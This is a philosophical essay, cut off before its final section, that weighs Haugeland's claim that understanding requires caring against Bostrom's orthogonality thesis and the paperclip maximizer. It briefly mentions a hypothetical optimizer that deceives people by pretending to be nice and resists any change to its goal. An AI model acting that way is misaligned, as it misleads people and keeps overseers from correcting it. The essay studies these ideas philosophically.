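# Does intelligence require caring? Haugeland, Dreyfus and the optimizer that can be given any goal

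## The claim and the optimizer it is aimed at

Philosophers disagree over whether a machine could be intelligent without caring about anything. The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) thought it could not. In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, takes the remark to mean that understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility, and that a system without them understands nothing, however good its answers are. Haugeland was one of the first doctoral students of Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research. Dreyfus held that things show up as relevant only to a being with concerns of its own.

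If they are right, there is a problem with a standard example in the literature on AI risk, the paperclip maximizer. This is an imaginary AI whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the example to a 2003 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine is supposed to be brilliant enough to do science, make plans and outwit people in pursuit of that goal. In a colloquium talk, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2025) discussed Haugeland's sentence alongside this machine, which he called a monster of instrumental rationality. He granted that it has a goal but said that the question of why that goal should matter to anyone cannot affect it.

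Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is thin intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Thick intelligence includes more, such as understanding, judgment or commitment. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way except when they fall on a future Tuesday. He will accept agony next Tuesday to escape the mildest pain on Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around it and so be intelligent in the thin sense.

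### How an optimizer chooses

An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well they are expected to serve a specified objective. The standard model of one is the expected-utility maximizer. It has a set of available actions, a set of possible outcomes, a probability P(s|a) for each outcome s given each action a, and a utility function U, which assigns every outcome a number. The rule is to choose the action a that maximizes

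Σₛ P(s|a) U(s)

For each action, the optimizer multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability under that action and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose a machine runs a workshop beside a beach and has enough electricity for one job today. It can run the wire press or send out a robot to count grains of sand (Bostrom's other example of a bizarre goal). The day will end in either outcome X, with 1,000 new paperclips and 100 grains counted, or outcome Y, with 200 new paperclips and 900 grains counted. Running the press makes X likely, and sending the robot makes Y likely.

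| Action | P(X) | P(Y) | Total if U counts paperclips | Total if U counts grains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the press | 0.8 | 0.2 | 840 | 260 |
| Send the robot | 0.3 | 0.7 | 440 | 660 |

When U is the number of paperclips, the press scores 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 200 = 840 and the robot scores 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 200 = 440, so the machine runs the press. If U is instead the number of grains counted, the press scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 260 and the robot scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 900 = 660, so the machine sends out the robot. The choice changes, but the probabilities and the method of calculating and comparing scores stay the same. Any skill the machine has lies in its forecasts and its search through possible actions, and both serve the new goal as well as the old one.

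Tarsney also says, in general terms, that the rule is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. He calls it a substantive assumption about what instrumental rationality requires, and he is sceptical of the argument that every sufficiently optimized agent must end up obeying it. The rule describes an ideal type, which real systems may fit well or badly.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends this independence from one decision rule to all possible agents. He describes intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. He says "more or less" because a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom is also explicit that the thesis concerns what is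 logically possible, so it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine the goal one had in mind.

The idea comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs move people to act only when joined with a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact there is, including facts about what is good, and still have no motivation to pursue the good. Bostrom welcomes this support, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, he argues, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. He adds that a system could be built so differently from people that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and its makers could still direct it at any goal. His thesis therefore does not require the optimizer to have anything like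 a human inner life.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies Hume's separation of facts from values to an extreme case: a paperclip maximizer that works entirely by answering factual questions, such as how many paperclips a policy would produce and which policy would produce a large number. Neither question contains an "ought" or a "better". Such a machine could take a person apart for her atoms without disagreeing with her about the value of human life, because it never computes anything about value. It is a clear example of what Haugeland meant by something that doesn't give a damn.

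An optimizer that can be given any goal is easy to imagine, but it might be impossible for some hidden reason. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to show that it is possible. He defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is simple enough to work with and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that seeks a reward signal. Whatever the reward signal, AIXI does at least as well as any other agent, up to a finite constant. But no computer could run it. So Armstrong imagines a super-agent of this kind with some goal G and asks it to design an AI that could run in the real world and would achieve G. With unlimited intelligence, it would find the best design. The super-agent is fictional, but whether a design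 works does not depend on who designed it, so Armstrong concludes that the designed AI is possible.

This argument needs more support, because the best feasible agent for G might still be a poor one if G were somehow incompatible with intelligence. Armstrong responds by listing what a critic would have to believe about some goal G: that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue it, that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to build one, and that this society could not even achieve G by its own efforts, acting as one large agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and it is hard to disagree when the goal is as simple as making paperclips.

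A follower of Haugeland can still object that the people in that society have something at stake, since they work on G because someone has paid, threatened or persuaded them. The same is true in Arbital's version, where people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips if aliens offered a million dollars for each one. Both cases show caring beings pursuing a pointless goal. For a machine that cares about nothing, the argument has to rely on AIXI. Armstrong notes there, in a footnote, that measuring whether a goal has been met raises the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a system get connected to things outside it, and he leaves that problem aside. Arbital concedes that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can only pursue functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would not be easy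 to rebuild it to pursue diamonds in the outside world. Neither point refutes Armstrong, whose thesis needs only one suitable design somewhere. But they raise the question of what makes a machine's goal about paperclips when the machine only ever receives numbers on an input line.

### Being about something, and caring

Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The term does not mean doing things on purpose. A thought about Paris, a map of a coastline and a sentence about unicorns all have intentionality, even though unicorns don't exist. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland distinguished two kinds. The words on a shopping list are about milk and eggs only because people use them that way. Their intentionality is derivative, meaning that it comes from something that already had intentionality.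 Original intentionality does not come from anything else. A variable named "paperclips" in a program seems to be like the words on the shopping list, because a programmer chose the name and could have called it anything. Haugeland thought that asking how anything could have original intentionality comes down to asking how anyone can be right or wrong about things, when which they are depends on the things themselves.

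"Care" translates *Sorge*, the term the German philosopher Martin Heidegger uses in *Being and Time* (1927) for the structure of a life whose own being is an issue for it, the kind of life each human being leads. It does not mean affection or kindness. A student nurse, for example, worries about a falling blood pressure, a late bus and a hard exam, but not about the colour of the bus, because she is trying to be a nurse and could fail at it. She found herself in a situation she did not wholly choose, she is working toward someone she might become, and she is busy with what is in front of her. If she comes to hate the job, she still cares in Heidegger's sense, since hating it is one way for it to matter. Haugeland's phrase "giving a damn" names the condition in which things matter to a being, including who it is, and Lemelin argues that this condition is Heidegger's care.

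### Two meanings of "indifferent to goals"

People who call the paperclip maximizer indifferent to goals may mean that its design accepts any goal, as the workshop machine accepted sand in place of paperclips. Or they may mean that nothing matters to it, including its own goal. Rousse (2026), in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, attributes both kinds of indifference to present AI systems, saying that they find effective means to goals that somebody else supplies and are "utterly indifferent to what they are doing".

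Things may still matter to a system whose design accepts any goal. Armstrong supplies an example in an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, though he uses it for a different purpose. He imagines a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poor countries. Surgeons operate on her goals and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". Armstrong admits that this is speculative. But if the operation is possible, her mind could always have taken a different goal, and it doesn't follow that the lives she was saving had never mattered to her. Perhaps surgery could not redirect real caring in this way, but showing that would take an argument about the nature of caring, which the fact that a design accepts any goal does not provide.

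Haugeland came close to connecting replaceable goals with a lack of caring. He told Pagondiotis that a computer cannot refuse to run whatever well-formed program has the highest priority, while a person can refuse what she is told to do. But the charity worker cannot refuse while under anaesthetic, so Haugeland must have meant a power she has when awake, to question and disown a goal. A replaceable utility function does not by itself show that a system lacks this power.

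The inference also fails in the other direction. Nothing matters to a mousetrap, yet nobody can give it an arbitrary goal such as counting sand. Where a goal came from also seems to make no difference to whether anything matters to the machine. According to Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* entry, many readers took the story to be about an AI told to make paperclips, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has since said that it was meant to be about an AI whose makers gave it some other goal and whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. Nobody gave that AI its paperclip goal, but it could still be true that nothing matters to it.

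Bostrom predicts that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips would have reason to prevent any change to that goal, because a changed agent would make fewer of them. Some readers may see this resistance as caring, but it comes from the same calculation as every other choice the machine makes. It is no better evidence that paperclips matter to the machine than the fact that it runs the press.

### The objection in three premises

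Haugeland's target in 1979 was the rule-based AI of his day, so turning his remark against the optimizer takes some reconstruction. The argument goes like this:

1. Genuine intelligence requires understanding.
2. Understanding requires caring.
3. An optimizer of this kind does not care about anything.
4. So it is not genuinely intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "understanding" and "caring" keep the same meanings throughout. A proponent of the argument must then defend the premises using those meanings.

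If "intelligence" means thick intelligence, then it requires understanding by definition, and defenders of orthogonality lose very little by conceding this. Armstrong accepts "superefficient algorithm" in place of "superintelligence", since he is concerned only with whether the agent can achieve its goals in general situations. (Whether the argument for catastrophic risk can rely on such a thin notion is a separate dispute, which Müller and Cannon (2021) opened in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* by arguing that it cannot.) The premise would trouble Armstrong only if it were a claim about performance, that a system that understands nothing will at some point fail to reach its goals as the range of situations widens.

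The central claim is that understanding requires caring. Haugeland first argued for it from what it takes to follow a story, and Dreyfus from how people find what is relevant. Each argument has to show that caring is necessary for understanding, when it might only be how humans happen to do it. Each also has to cover enough kinds of understanding. Perhaps nobody can understand a joke about shame without ever having been ashamed, but it is less obvious that one needs a stake in anything to understand that steel wire bends. The paperclip maximizer works mostly with materials like wire, but one of the strategies Arbital lists for it is to pretend to be nice for now, and to deceive people it would have to get shame and pride right often enough to be believed.

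Whether the claim that the optimizer does not care is true depends on what caring is. Bostrom writes of artificial agents that "care instrumentally" about their own survival, and Arbital of an agent that makes paperclips because paperclips are what it wants. If caring only requires ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking, the claim is false. If caring is what Heidegger described, the claim is much more plausible, since nothing in the expected-utility formula specifies what sort of being the agent is or whether it might fail at being one. But a formula can omit much of what is true of an agent. Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that programmers write into a machine from one that merely summarizes an agent's preferences from outside, and economists have long used the second kind to describe people, who do care. He also points out that neural networks, like humans, have no separate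 utility function that anyone could remove and replace. Tarsney describes language agents, in which a user states an objective in ordinary words and a language model plans how to reach it. These agents are built on neural networks, so the formula alone cannot establish that nothing matters to them.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument rules out only optimizers that do not care. To rule out a mind that does care, but about paperclips, it would need the further claim that the nature of caring limits what a mind can care about.

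## Haugeland's first argument: reading a story takes a reader with something at stake

In *Understanding natural language* (1979), an essay in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Haugeland asks what a computer would need to understand ordinary English. He thought language was a good test of machine intelligence in general, because nobody can understand a text without understanding what it is about. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay, he also liked that the test was clear, since one can check whether the machine is able to answer the questions that a competent person could answer after reading the same text.

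Haugeland argued that a reader cannot build up the meaning of a passage from its words alone, because the words make sense only within a larger whole. The four wholes he described are a set of rules, the stock of common knowledge, the situation in a story, and the reader's own life. He called dependence on each a kind of holism.

### From chess to the moon in the well

Suppose someone claims that a strange object plays chess. According to Lemelin, Haugeland thought that to convince a sceptic, the claimant would have to specify the object's inputs and outputs and supply a reliable manual for translating the outputs into chess moves. The sceptic would then play against it. One output proves nothing, since it makes sense as a queen move only if earlier outputs were certain knight and bishop moves. But if the translated moves remain legal and sensible for a whole game, the sceptic can hardly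 attribute them to chance. Haugeland called this the holism of intentional interpretation. This test does not require the object to care about winning, and any ordinary chess program passes it.

Common-sense holism is harder to satisfy. Haugeland's example is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could refer to the bathtub, but a reader picks the raincoat because she knows people leave wet coats where they can drip, and that a wet bathtub is no reason to put a coat in it. She also ignores the colour of the coat and where in the tub it lies. No dictionary contains this knowledge, and nobody can list in advance which parts of it a reader will need for the next sentence. Haugeland said that common sense is "freshly relevant to each new sentence", whereas the rules of chess stay fixed throughout the game.

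The AI programs of the 1970s handled such sentences badly. Researchers later used them to build the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a small change of wording changes what a pronoun refers to. In "I put the raincoat in the bathtub because it was dripping", "it" refers to the coat, but if "dripping" becomes "empty", "it" refers to the tub. Lemelin reports that the researchers who ran the challenge, including the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, now concede that language models have overcome it. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun have questioned whether it ever tested common sense. ChatGPT gets the raincoat sentence right, and explains that a wet bathtub would give no clear reason for leaving the coat there. That answer is weak evidence by itself, because the sentence has been in print since 1979.

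Haugeland illustrated situation holism with a tale about Khoja, a comic figure of Middle Eastern folklore. Khoja looks down a well one evening, sees the moon, and decides that it won't help anyone down there. He lowers a hook on a rope, and the hook catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes loose and he falls on his back. From there he sees the moon back in the sky where it belongs, and he is proud of what he has done.

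Each sentence of the tale is easy to understand, but none mentions a reflection or the fact that the moon never left the sky. The reader has to keep track of both what is happening and what Khoja thinks is happening, and see that when the hook comes off the rock, he thinks the moon has come free. Haugeland also mentioned mystery novels, where the reader can tell which words needed careful handling only from the whole plot.

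### The rat, the devil and the snake

Existential holism is the fourth kind, and Haugeland located it "manifestly in the reader". His main example is an anecdote about a friend whose pet white rat was tame enough to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat and it bolted up the inside of her jeans, where she might squash it if she took a step. She took her jeans down, "very sheepishly", to get the rat out, and passers-by clapped.

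Most people find this funny, and Haugeland thought that most of the amusement comes from her embarrassment. He argued that only a being with a sense of itself can be embarrassed. That sense must matter to it, and events must be able to compromise it awkwardly. Khoja's pride seems to need the same thing, so the third and fourth kinds of holism are less distinct than the order of the examples suggests.

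In another of Haugeland's stories, Ralph asks his new friend Lucifer how someone so brilliant and beautiful got kicked out of heaven. Lucifer suggests a game in which he sits on a rock while Ralph goes on praising him. After some hours Ralph is bored and proposes that they take turns. "Ahh," Lucifer sighs, "that's all I said." A reader needs some theology to see that God is the one who sits in heaven and receives praise. She also needs to see that Lucifer is passing off a cataclysmic betrayal as a small slip. Haugeland thought readers recognise this because they have felt guilt themselves, on a smaller scale, and know the temptation to play it down.

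The last example is a fable from Aesop. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The father cuts off the snake's tail with an axe, and the snake nearly ruins the farm by biting his animals. The farmer then brings the snake some sweets and proposes that they be friends again, since they are now even. The snake refuses because the farmer can never forget his dead son, nor the snake its missing tail. A reader who accepted the farmer's idea that the injuries cancel out would miss the point of the fable.

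From such cases Haugeland concluded that caring about guilt or folly, self-respect or achievement, life or death takes a being that "cares about who it is, as some sort of enduring whole". He added: "And only such a being can read." The reasoning that leads there from the rat can be set out as follows:

1. To understand the anecdote, a reader has to appreciate that the woman is embarrassed.
2. Only a being that cares about who it is can be embarrassed.
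3. Only a being that can be embarrassed can appreciate someone else's embarrassment.
4. Almost every text involves embarrassment, guilt, pride, loss or something else of this sort.
5. So only a being that cares about who it is can understand almost any text.

Premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 is much less secure, because having an emotion and recognising it are different abilities. A doctor who has never had a migraine can diagnose one and explain to the patient's employer why she needs a dark room. Haugeland could answer that the doctor has had other pains and is drawing on those. Nobody can test premise 3 on human beings, because everyone who can follow the story of the rat has also been embarrassed at some time, and in 1979 there were no other readers to compare them with.

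Haugeland allowed exceptions to premise 4 in "a few highly restricted domains", such as playing chess, making airline reservations and analysing mass spectra (the measurements chemists use to identify molecules). Everywhere else, he thought, even the most ordinary conversations are "fraught with life and all its meanings". He therefore rejected the plan of teaching computers everyday English first and literature later. If a system with nothing at stake can analyse mass spectra, it can presumably analyse steel too, so this argument would not count against the paperclip maximizer's metallurgy, though it would apply once the machine had to understand people.

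### Whether a programmed goal already matters to the machine

Haugeland based his argument on concern with who one is, which he wrote "plausibly matters for its own sake". Machines, he wrote, "(at present) lack any personality", so they cannot be personally involved in anything and, on these grounds, nothing can really matter to them. A chess program works toward checkmate and ranks wins above losses, but on this view it has nothing at stake in the game.

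The paperclip maximizer makes this answer harder to defend, because paperclips are its final goal and it pursues them for their own sake. Haugeland must therefore require more than a final goal. He must mean that things matter only to a being with a personality of its own, and that a machine can have a goal without having a personality. This position is coherent, but in the 1979 essay he supports it mostly by pointing to the machines of the time. He wrote "at present", which leaves open that a later machine might have a personality. He also called concern with who one is "at least one issue" of the required kind, so he allowed that there might be others.

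By 2006 Haugeland was less cautious. In an interview with Pagondiotis about people who refuse an order out of love, faith or conscience, he called it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that such a person is only following a higher-priority rule, much as a secure operating system can block another program. Refusing, he said, means "standing up and deciding who one is", and he was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot do it. His confidence came from a theory of commitment that he worked out after the 1979 essay. The story of the rat does not establish that machines are incapable of such refusal.

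### The German word for "sheepish"

Haugeland made one testable prediction. German equivalents of "sheepish" can suggest that a person is simple (*einfältig*, for example), stupid (*dumm*) or bashful (*verlegen*). He claimed that a translator could choose the right one for the rat story only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was.

"Appreciating" can mean two things here. If it means working out that the woman was embarrassed, the prediction is reasonable, but a machine might work that out without caring about anything. The prediction supports Haugeland's conclusion only if "appreciating" means knowing what embarrassment feels like. In that case, the prediction is that a machine with no sense of self will choose the wrong word, or choose the right one by luck.

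His example is also too easy. In current English "sheepish" nearly always means embarrassed, so a program that always wrote *verlegen* would translate the anecdote correctly without understanding anything. A fair test would use many situations and would not reveal the emotion in a single word.

Psychologists have tests rather like this. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Tests of this type usually describe a situation and ask what someone in it would feel or what would be the best thing to do. The answers are scored, so the results don't depend on what the test-taker claims about itself. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with a human average of 56% in the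 studies that first validated the tests. Published tests may also appear in a model's training data. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for all five tests, and the researchers gave the old and new versions to 467 people. They judged ChatGPT-4 proficient at writing such tests as well as solving them, and memory of the old answers would not so easily explain its ability to write them.

These models are now old, and even they were better than people at naming the emotion in a described scene. Choosing between *dumm* and *verlegen* is easier. If Haugeland predicted that a machine could not make such choices reliably, he was wrong.

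More demanding studies have found differences between models and people, some involving the emotions in his examples. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared the feelings that people and language models attribute to someone who breaks a social norm and to those who see it happen. For the person who breaks the norm, the human rates were about 19% for shame and 22% for guilt. Closed models, whose makers keep them private, came fairly close, with 13 to 17% for shame and 19 to 27% for guilt. Open models, which anyone can download, overestimated both, with 24 to 28% for shame and 28 to 32% for guilt.

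People can feel ashamed of what someone else has done, especially a relative or close friend. Among human observers, the combined rate of shame and guilt was about 19% for those with strong ties to the offender and about 9% for strangers. The models predicted too little of these self-focused emotions in observers and too much of the emotions directed at other people. They also linked shame more closely to guilt, and less closely to embarrassment, than people do.

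A reader of the rat story is an observer too, and Haugeland's claim was about what the story does to her sense of herself. A defender could fairly say that Haugeland would have expected a machine to go wrong here. But the models expected some shame in roughly the right places and got only the amount wrong, as people also do when they judge strangers from another culture. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found mismatches between models and people over social emotions in the United States, Chile and Mexico, and warned that newer models might give different results. The gap between open and closed models in *Beyond Right and Wrong* also suggests that accuracy depends on how developers build and train a model, which we would not expect if the whole difficulty were that no model cares about anything.

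*HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models at giving emotional support, adds evidence from conversation. Over thousands of comparisons between pairs of replies, the best models agreed with human evaluators about 78.7% of the time, and in some cases people perceived more empathy in a model's replies than in an average human's. The researchers nevertheless concluded that models reproduce the form of empathy better than its function. Models relied on warmth and fluency, while people used a wider range of strategies and showed more moral sensitivity and a better sense of context. This evidence is closer to what Haugeland had in mind than a multiple-choice score is. But a better model could use a wider range of strategies, and that would not show that it had begun to care.

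### Lemelin's reply

Suppose a machine does as well as a person on every reading test anyone can devise. Then either Haugeland is wrong that only a being that cares can read, or the machine cares, or it isn't reading. Lemelin takes the last position. He grants that today's language models appear to meet every condition Haugeland set for the first three holisms, and he sees no sign of a limit in principle on what their outputs can achieve, but he denies that they understand anything.

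Lemelin bases this on a distinction between additive and transformative accounts of understanding. On an additive account, understanding is a sum of separable abilities that a system can acquire one by one. Lemelin finds this assumption on both sides of the debate. Enthusiasts expect understanding to arrive with more data and larger networks, while some critics think that machines already have most of what people have and lack one special feature. An additive reading of Haugeland would be that a person and a language model do the same thing with the raincoat sentence, and that the person also has a sense of self, which she needs for the rat example. Lemelin admits that the 1979 essay lends itself to this reading and that the reading fits the evidence.

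The transformative account comes from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason fundamentally changes what perceiving is for human beings, rather than being added to the perception an animal has. Lemelin argues that caring changes understanding in the same way. In his view the first three holisms are three sides of one structure, and each has its own relation to time. Fixed rules belong to the present, common sense is inherited from the past, and following a plot means anticipating a future. These match the three sides of Heidegger's care: the student nurse's present task, the situation she found herself in, and the person she is trying to become. She reads the sentence about the raincoat as someone who has been caught in the rain and has to be somewhere tomorrow. A language model may give the same answer, but on this account its ability is entirely different from hers, not the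 same ability without the caring.

Lemelin argues that what looks like understanding in another form is not the same ability. He thinks understanding differs from flight in this respect. Airplanes clearly fly even though they don't flap their wings, and people usually conclude from this that one ability can exist in very different forms.

### What could count against the reply

Lemelin's version protects Haugeland's claim from the test scores, but it gives up the risk of being proved wrong, which Haugeland valued. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that scientific claims deserve belief because scientists stick their necks out, and that astrology and folklore are not credible because they don't take that risk. The prediction about "sheepish" carried that risk. In the same interview, Haugeland compared himself with the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering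 Chinese messages by following rules written in English, and concluded that a computer running such rules would understand nothing even if it worked beautifully. Haugeland thought this was beside the point, since nobody had suggested that the part that follows the rules would understand Chinese by itself. He said that he had instead noted the "matter-of-fact empirical failure" of the language systems of the time. Lemelin's version can no longer rely on that failure, so it is much closer to Searle's position.

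Human cases do not help to test the reply either, because even a bored or depressed reader cares in Heidegger's sense, as does the nurse who hates her job. If such a reader followed the story of the rat, that would not show that someone can follow a story without caring.

Lemelin does appeal to behaviour at one point. He writes that language models show a "demonstrated indifference" to the stakes of what they produce, and he cites a lawsuit in which a mother says a chatbot led her son to kill himself. If careless behaviour is evidence that a system does not understand, then careful behaviour should be at least some evidence that it does. He could avoid this by saying that behaviour is irrelevant either way, but then he could not use the indifference of present systems to support his view.

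If caring transforms every part of understanding, one might expect its absence to show everywhere, in sentences about raincoats as much as in stories about shame. But the evidence so far seems to fit an additive account better. Language models have overcome the pronoun puzzles, and the remaining differences appear in subtle judgments about feelings and in how to comfort someone. Lemelin could reply that the transformation need not affect outputs. In that case his view is compatible with any results and gives no reason to expect a machine that cares about nothing to fail at any task, so a defender of the orthogonality thesis could accept it without changing any predictions.

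The reply would still matter if it were true, since not every truth about minds has to show in test results. But it would then have to rest on philosophical argument, and the comparison with Boyle supports less than Lemelin needs. Boyle accepts that animals perceive, and holds that they share a general structure with humans which exists in two different forms. By the same reasoning, language models would have a different kind of understanding from people, rather than none.

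To get the stronger conclusion, Lemelin argues that without care there are no objects for a system to understand, because nothing is available to the system as the thing it is. His example is a biologist who studies cell division. If she cares about getting it right, she cannot draw the boundaries of things wherever she likes. She has to revise them to fit the details of the cells, and whether she does so matters to who she is. This is a convincing picture of a good biologist, but it shows only that someone who cares will revise her boundaries to fit the cells. The argument needs the converse, that nothing could do this unless it cared.

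## Existential commitment: why Haugeland thought objective thought needs responsibility

Haugeland argued for that converse about two decades after the essay about the rat, in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), the final essay in his collection *Having Thought*, and in "Authentic Intentionality" (2002). He argued that to think about an object, one must be able to be wrong about it. Being wrong requires standards that one's findings could violate, and a standard rules nothing out unless someone insists on it. Haugeland concluded that thought about objects requires a commitment to standards and a willingness to take responsibility for them. The argument doesn't rely on shame or guilt, so if it works, it applies to thought about steel wire as well as stories.

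### Being wrong when nothing is broken

Haugeland gives the example of a bird that avoids yellow butterflies because, where its species evolved, most yellow ones are poisonous and most others are not. If the bird, healthy and in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is safe to eat, Haugeland thought there were no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, though that seems the natural description. The bird responded to yellow, as any normal bird of its species would, and its biology gives no reason to read "poison" into the response. A biologist can tell that a bird's detector is faulty, but on Haugeland's view she cannot find one that works properly and still gets things wrong.

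The same trouble arises with people. Someone who says "deer" on seeing a deer, and also on seeing a distant cow, may be mistaken about the cow, or he may mean "deer or distant cow" by the word, in which case he is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. His neighbours can correct him if they use the word differently, but Haugeland did not think that social agreement solved the problem. A whole village can be wrong about whether its well is safe, though it can't be wrong about which greetings are proper, because a greeting is proper if everyone treats it as proper. Haugeland saw a "fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that doesn't allow a whole community to be wrong.

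Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, replies that the bird does make a mistake. Avoiding yellow is supposed to help it feed. If it goes hungry because it avoids a harmless yellow butterfly, or dies from eating a rare poisonous orange one, something has gone wrong although no part of the bird has failed. She compares this to falling outside one's house because an optical illusion made twelve steps look like ten. She calls such cases mindless misrepresentation, because nobody could hold the bird or the person responsible. She contrasts them with the case of Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learnt that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Joe should have done better. His claim is also false whether or not it causes him trouble, whereas the bird's mistake is only a failure to feed itself safely.

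Toribio's point about the bird is hard to reject. If a paperclip machine takes brittle wire for good wire and the press jams, the machine has made the bird's kind of mistake without any commitment. Haugeland's argument must therefore be limited to Joe's kind of mistake, in which a claim is false of its object whatever follows from believing it. Toribio herself ties mistakes like Joe's to responsibility.

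### A bishop on the wrong colour

Haugeland used chess to explain how such mistakes are possible. Constitutive standards fix what can count as an object in a domain. In chess they determine what a bishop is, so a button can serve as one if the players move it as a bishop. Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland's description of two kinds of skill that a player needs. Mundane skills let the player recognise and handle the pieces, for example by telling a bishop from a pawn or a diagonal from a straight line. Constitutive skills let the player tell whether what happens on the board accords with the standards. A player who could not recognise bishops could not tell whether one had moved illegally, and without the standards there would be no bishops to recognise.

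A chess player remembers capturing her opponent's light-squared bishop early in the game. Twenty moves later she sees a bishop of his on a light square, though none of his pawns has reached the far end of the board to become a new one. Neither the memory nor the observation is suspicious by itself, but they conflict because bishops move only diagonally, so they never leave the colour they start on. Perhaps she has misremembered which bishop she took, or the piece is really a badly carved pawn, or somebody has knocked it onto the next square. She checks the written record of the moves to find out.

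She might have shrugged and decided that bishops sometimes change colour. Then she would have had nothing to investigate, and nothing she saw on the board could ever show that she had misidentified a piece. Her two findings conflict only because she is committed to the rule about diagonals and won't put up with a breach of it. Haugeland wrote that if people revise their skills casually, at the first sign of trouble, all testing "is a farce". *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, an account of rules that draws on his work, also makes resilience a requirement of genuine rule-following.

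She also has to be able to notice the moves she refuses to accept. Haugeland called illegal moves conceivable but not possible, meaning that a player can recognise one but will not let it stand as a move in the game. Someone who could not see the colours of the squares could not use the rule to test anything, because no position would ever look wrong to her.

Her refusal has a limit. If bishops keep turning up on the wrong colour no matter what she checks, she will have to conclude that her opponent is playing some other game, or none, and stop. Haugeland calls it existential commitment to hold oneself to an understanding of the world while being ready to give it up if it fails. An ordinary chess program also rejects illegal moves, and a programmer could add an instruction to quit after ten of them. Haugeland would reply that the program is then following one more instruction, and that a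 machine that cannot refuse its instructions has not committed itself to anything.

### Two kinds of responsibility

People did not invent the fact that deer do not turn into cows, as they invented the rules of chess. Suppose a walker thinks she sees a deer across a valley. As she gets closer she sees a cow, and she goes on seeing a cow from twenty different angles. Her first judgment conflicts with the later ones only because she holds that deer do not turn into cows. Since the later judgments fit together and far outnumber the first, she concludes that the first was wrong. She cannot have meant "deer or distant cow" by "deer", because she treats her first judgment as one she has to take back.

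Haugeland described science to Pagondiotis in similar terms. A body of laws is compatible with only some of the results that skilled experimenters with good equipment could conceivably get, so the results can always conflict with the laws. He said that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflict could not be a scientist. He used the term "ordinary responsibility" for caring whether theory and observation agree. This responsibility drives most research, and it mostly succeeds.

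Sometimes it fails even after great effort. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called this state a crisis, and Haugeland identified it with what Heidegger called anxiety. Scientists then have a deeper responsibility to face the possibility that the whole theory has to go. Haugeland, following Heidegger, called this authenticity. Astronomy has an example of each kind of responsibility. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, looked for an unknown planet pulling on it, and found Neptune. They tried the same approach when Mercury strayed, but never found the planet they were looking for close to the Sun, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's.

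Haugeland said that authentic responsibility is necessary "at least sometimes and in some people". He needed a qualification like this because many people who measured Mercury's position were certainly thinking about Mercury, yet never considered giving up Newton's theory. But if a technician's measurements can be about a planet because someone else in the profession would face up to a crisis, it isn't obvious why the measurements of a machine in the same observatory couldn't be too. (Bennett Helm has since treated the commitment as one that people hold jointly.) Haugeland could answer that the technician is at least capable of facing a crisis herself, but he would then need a separate reason to think that no machine is.

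### What a calculator lacks

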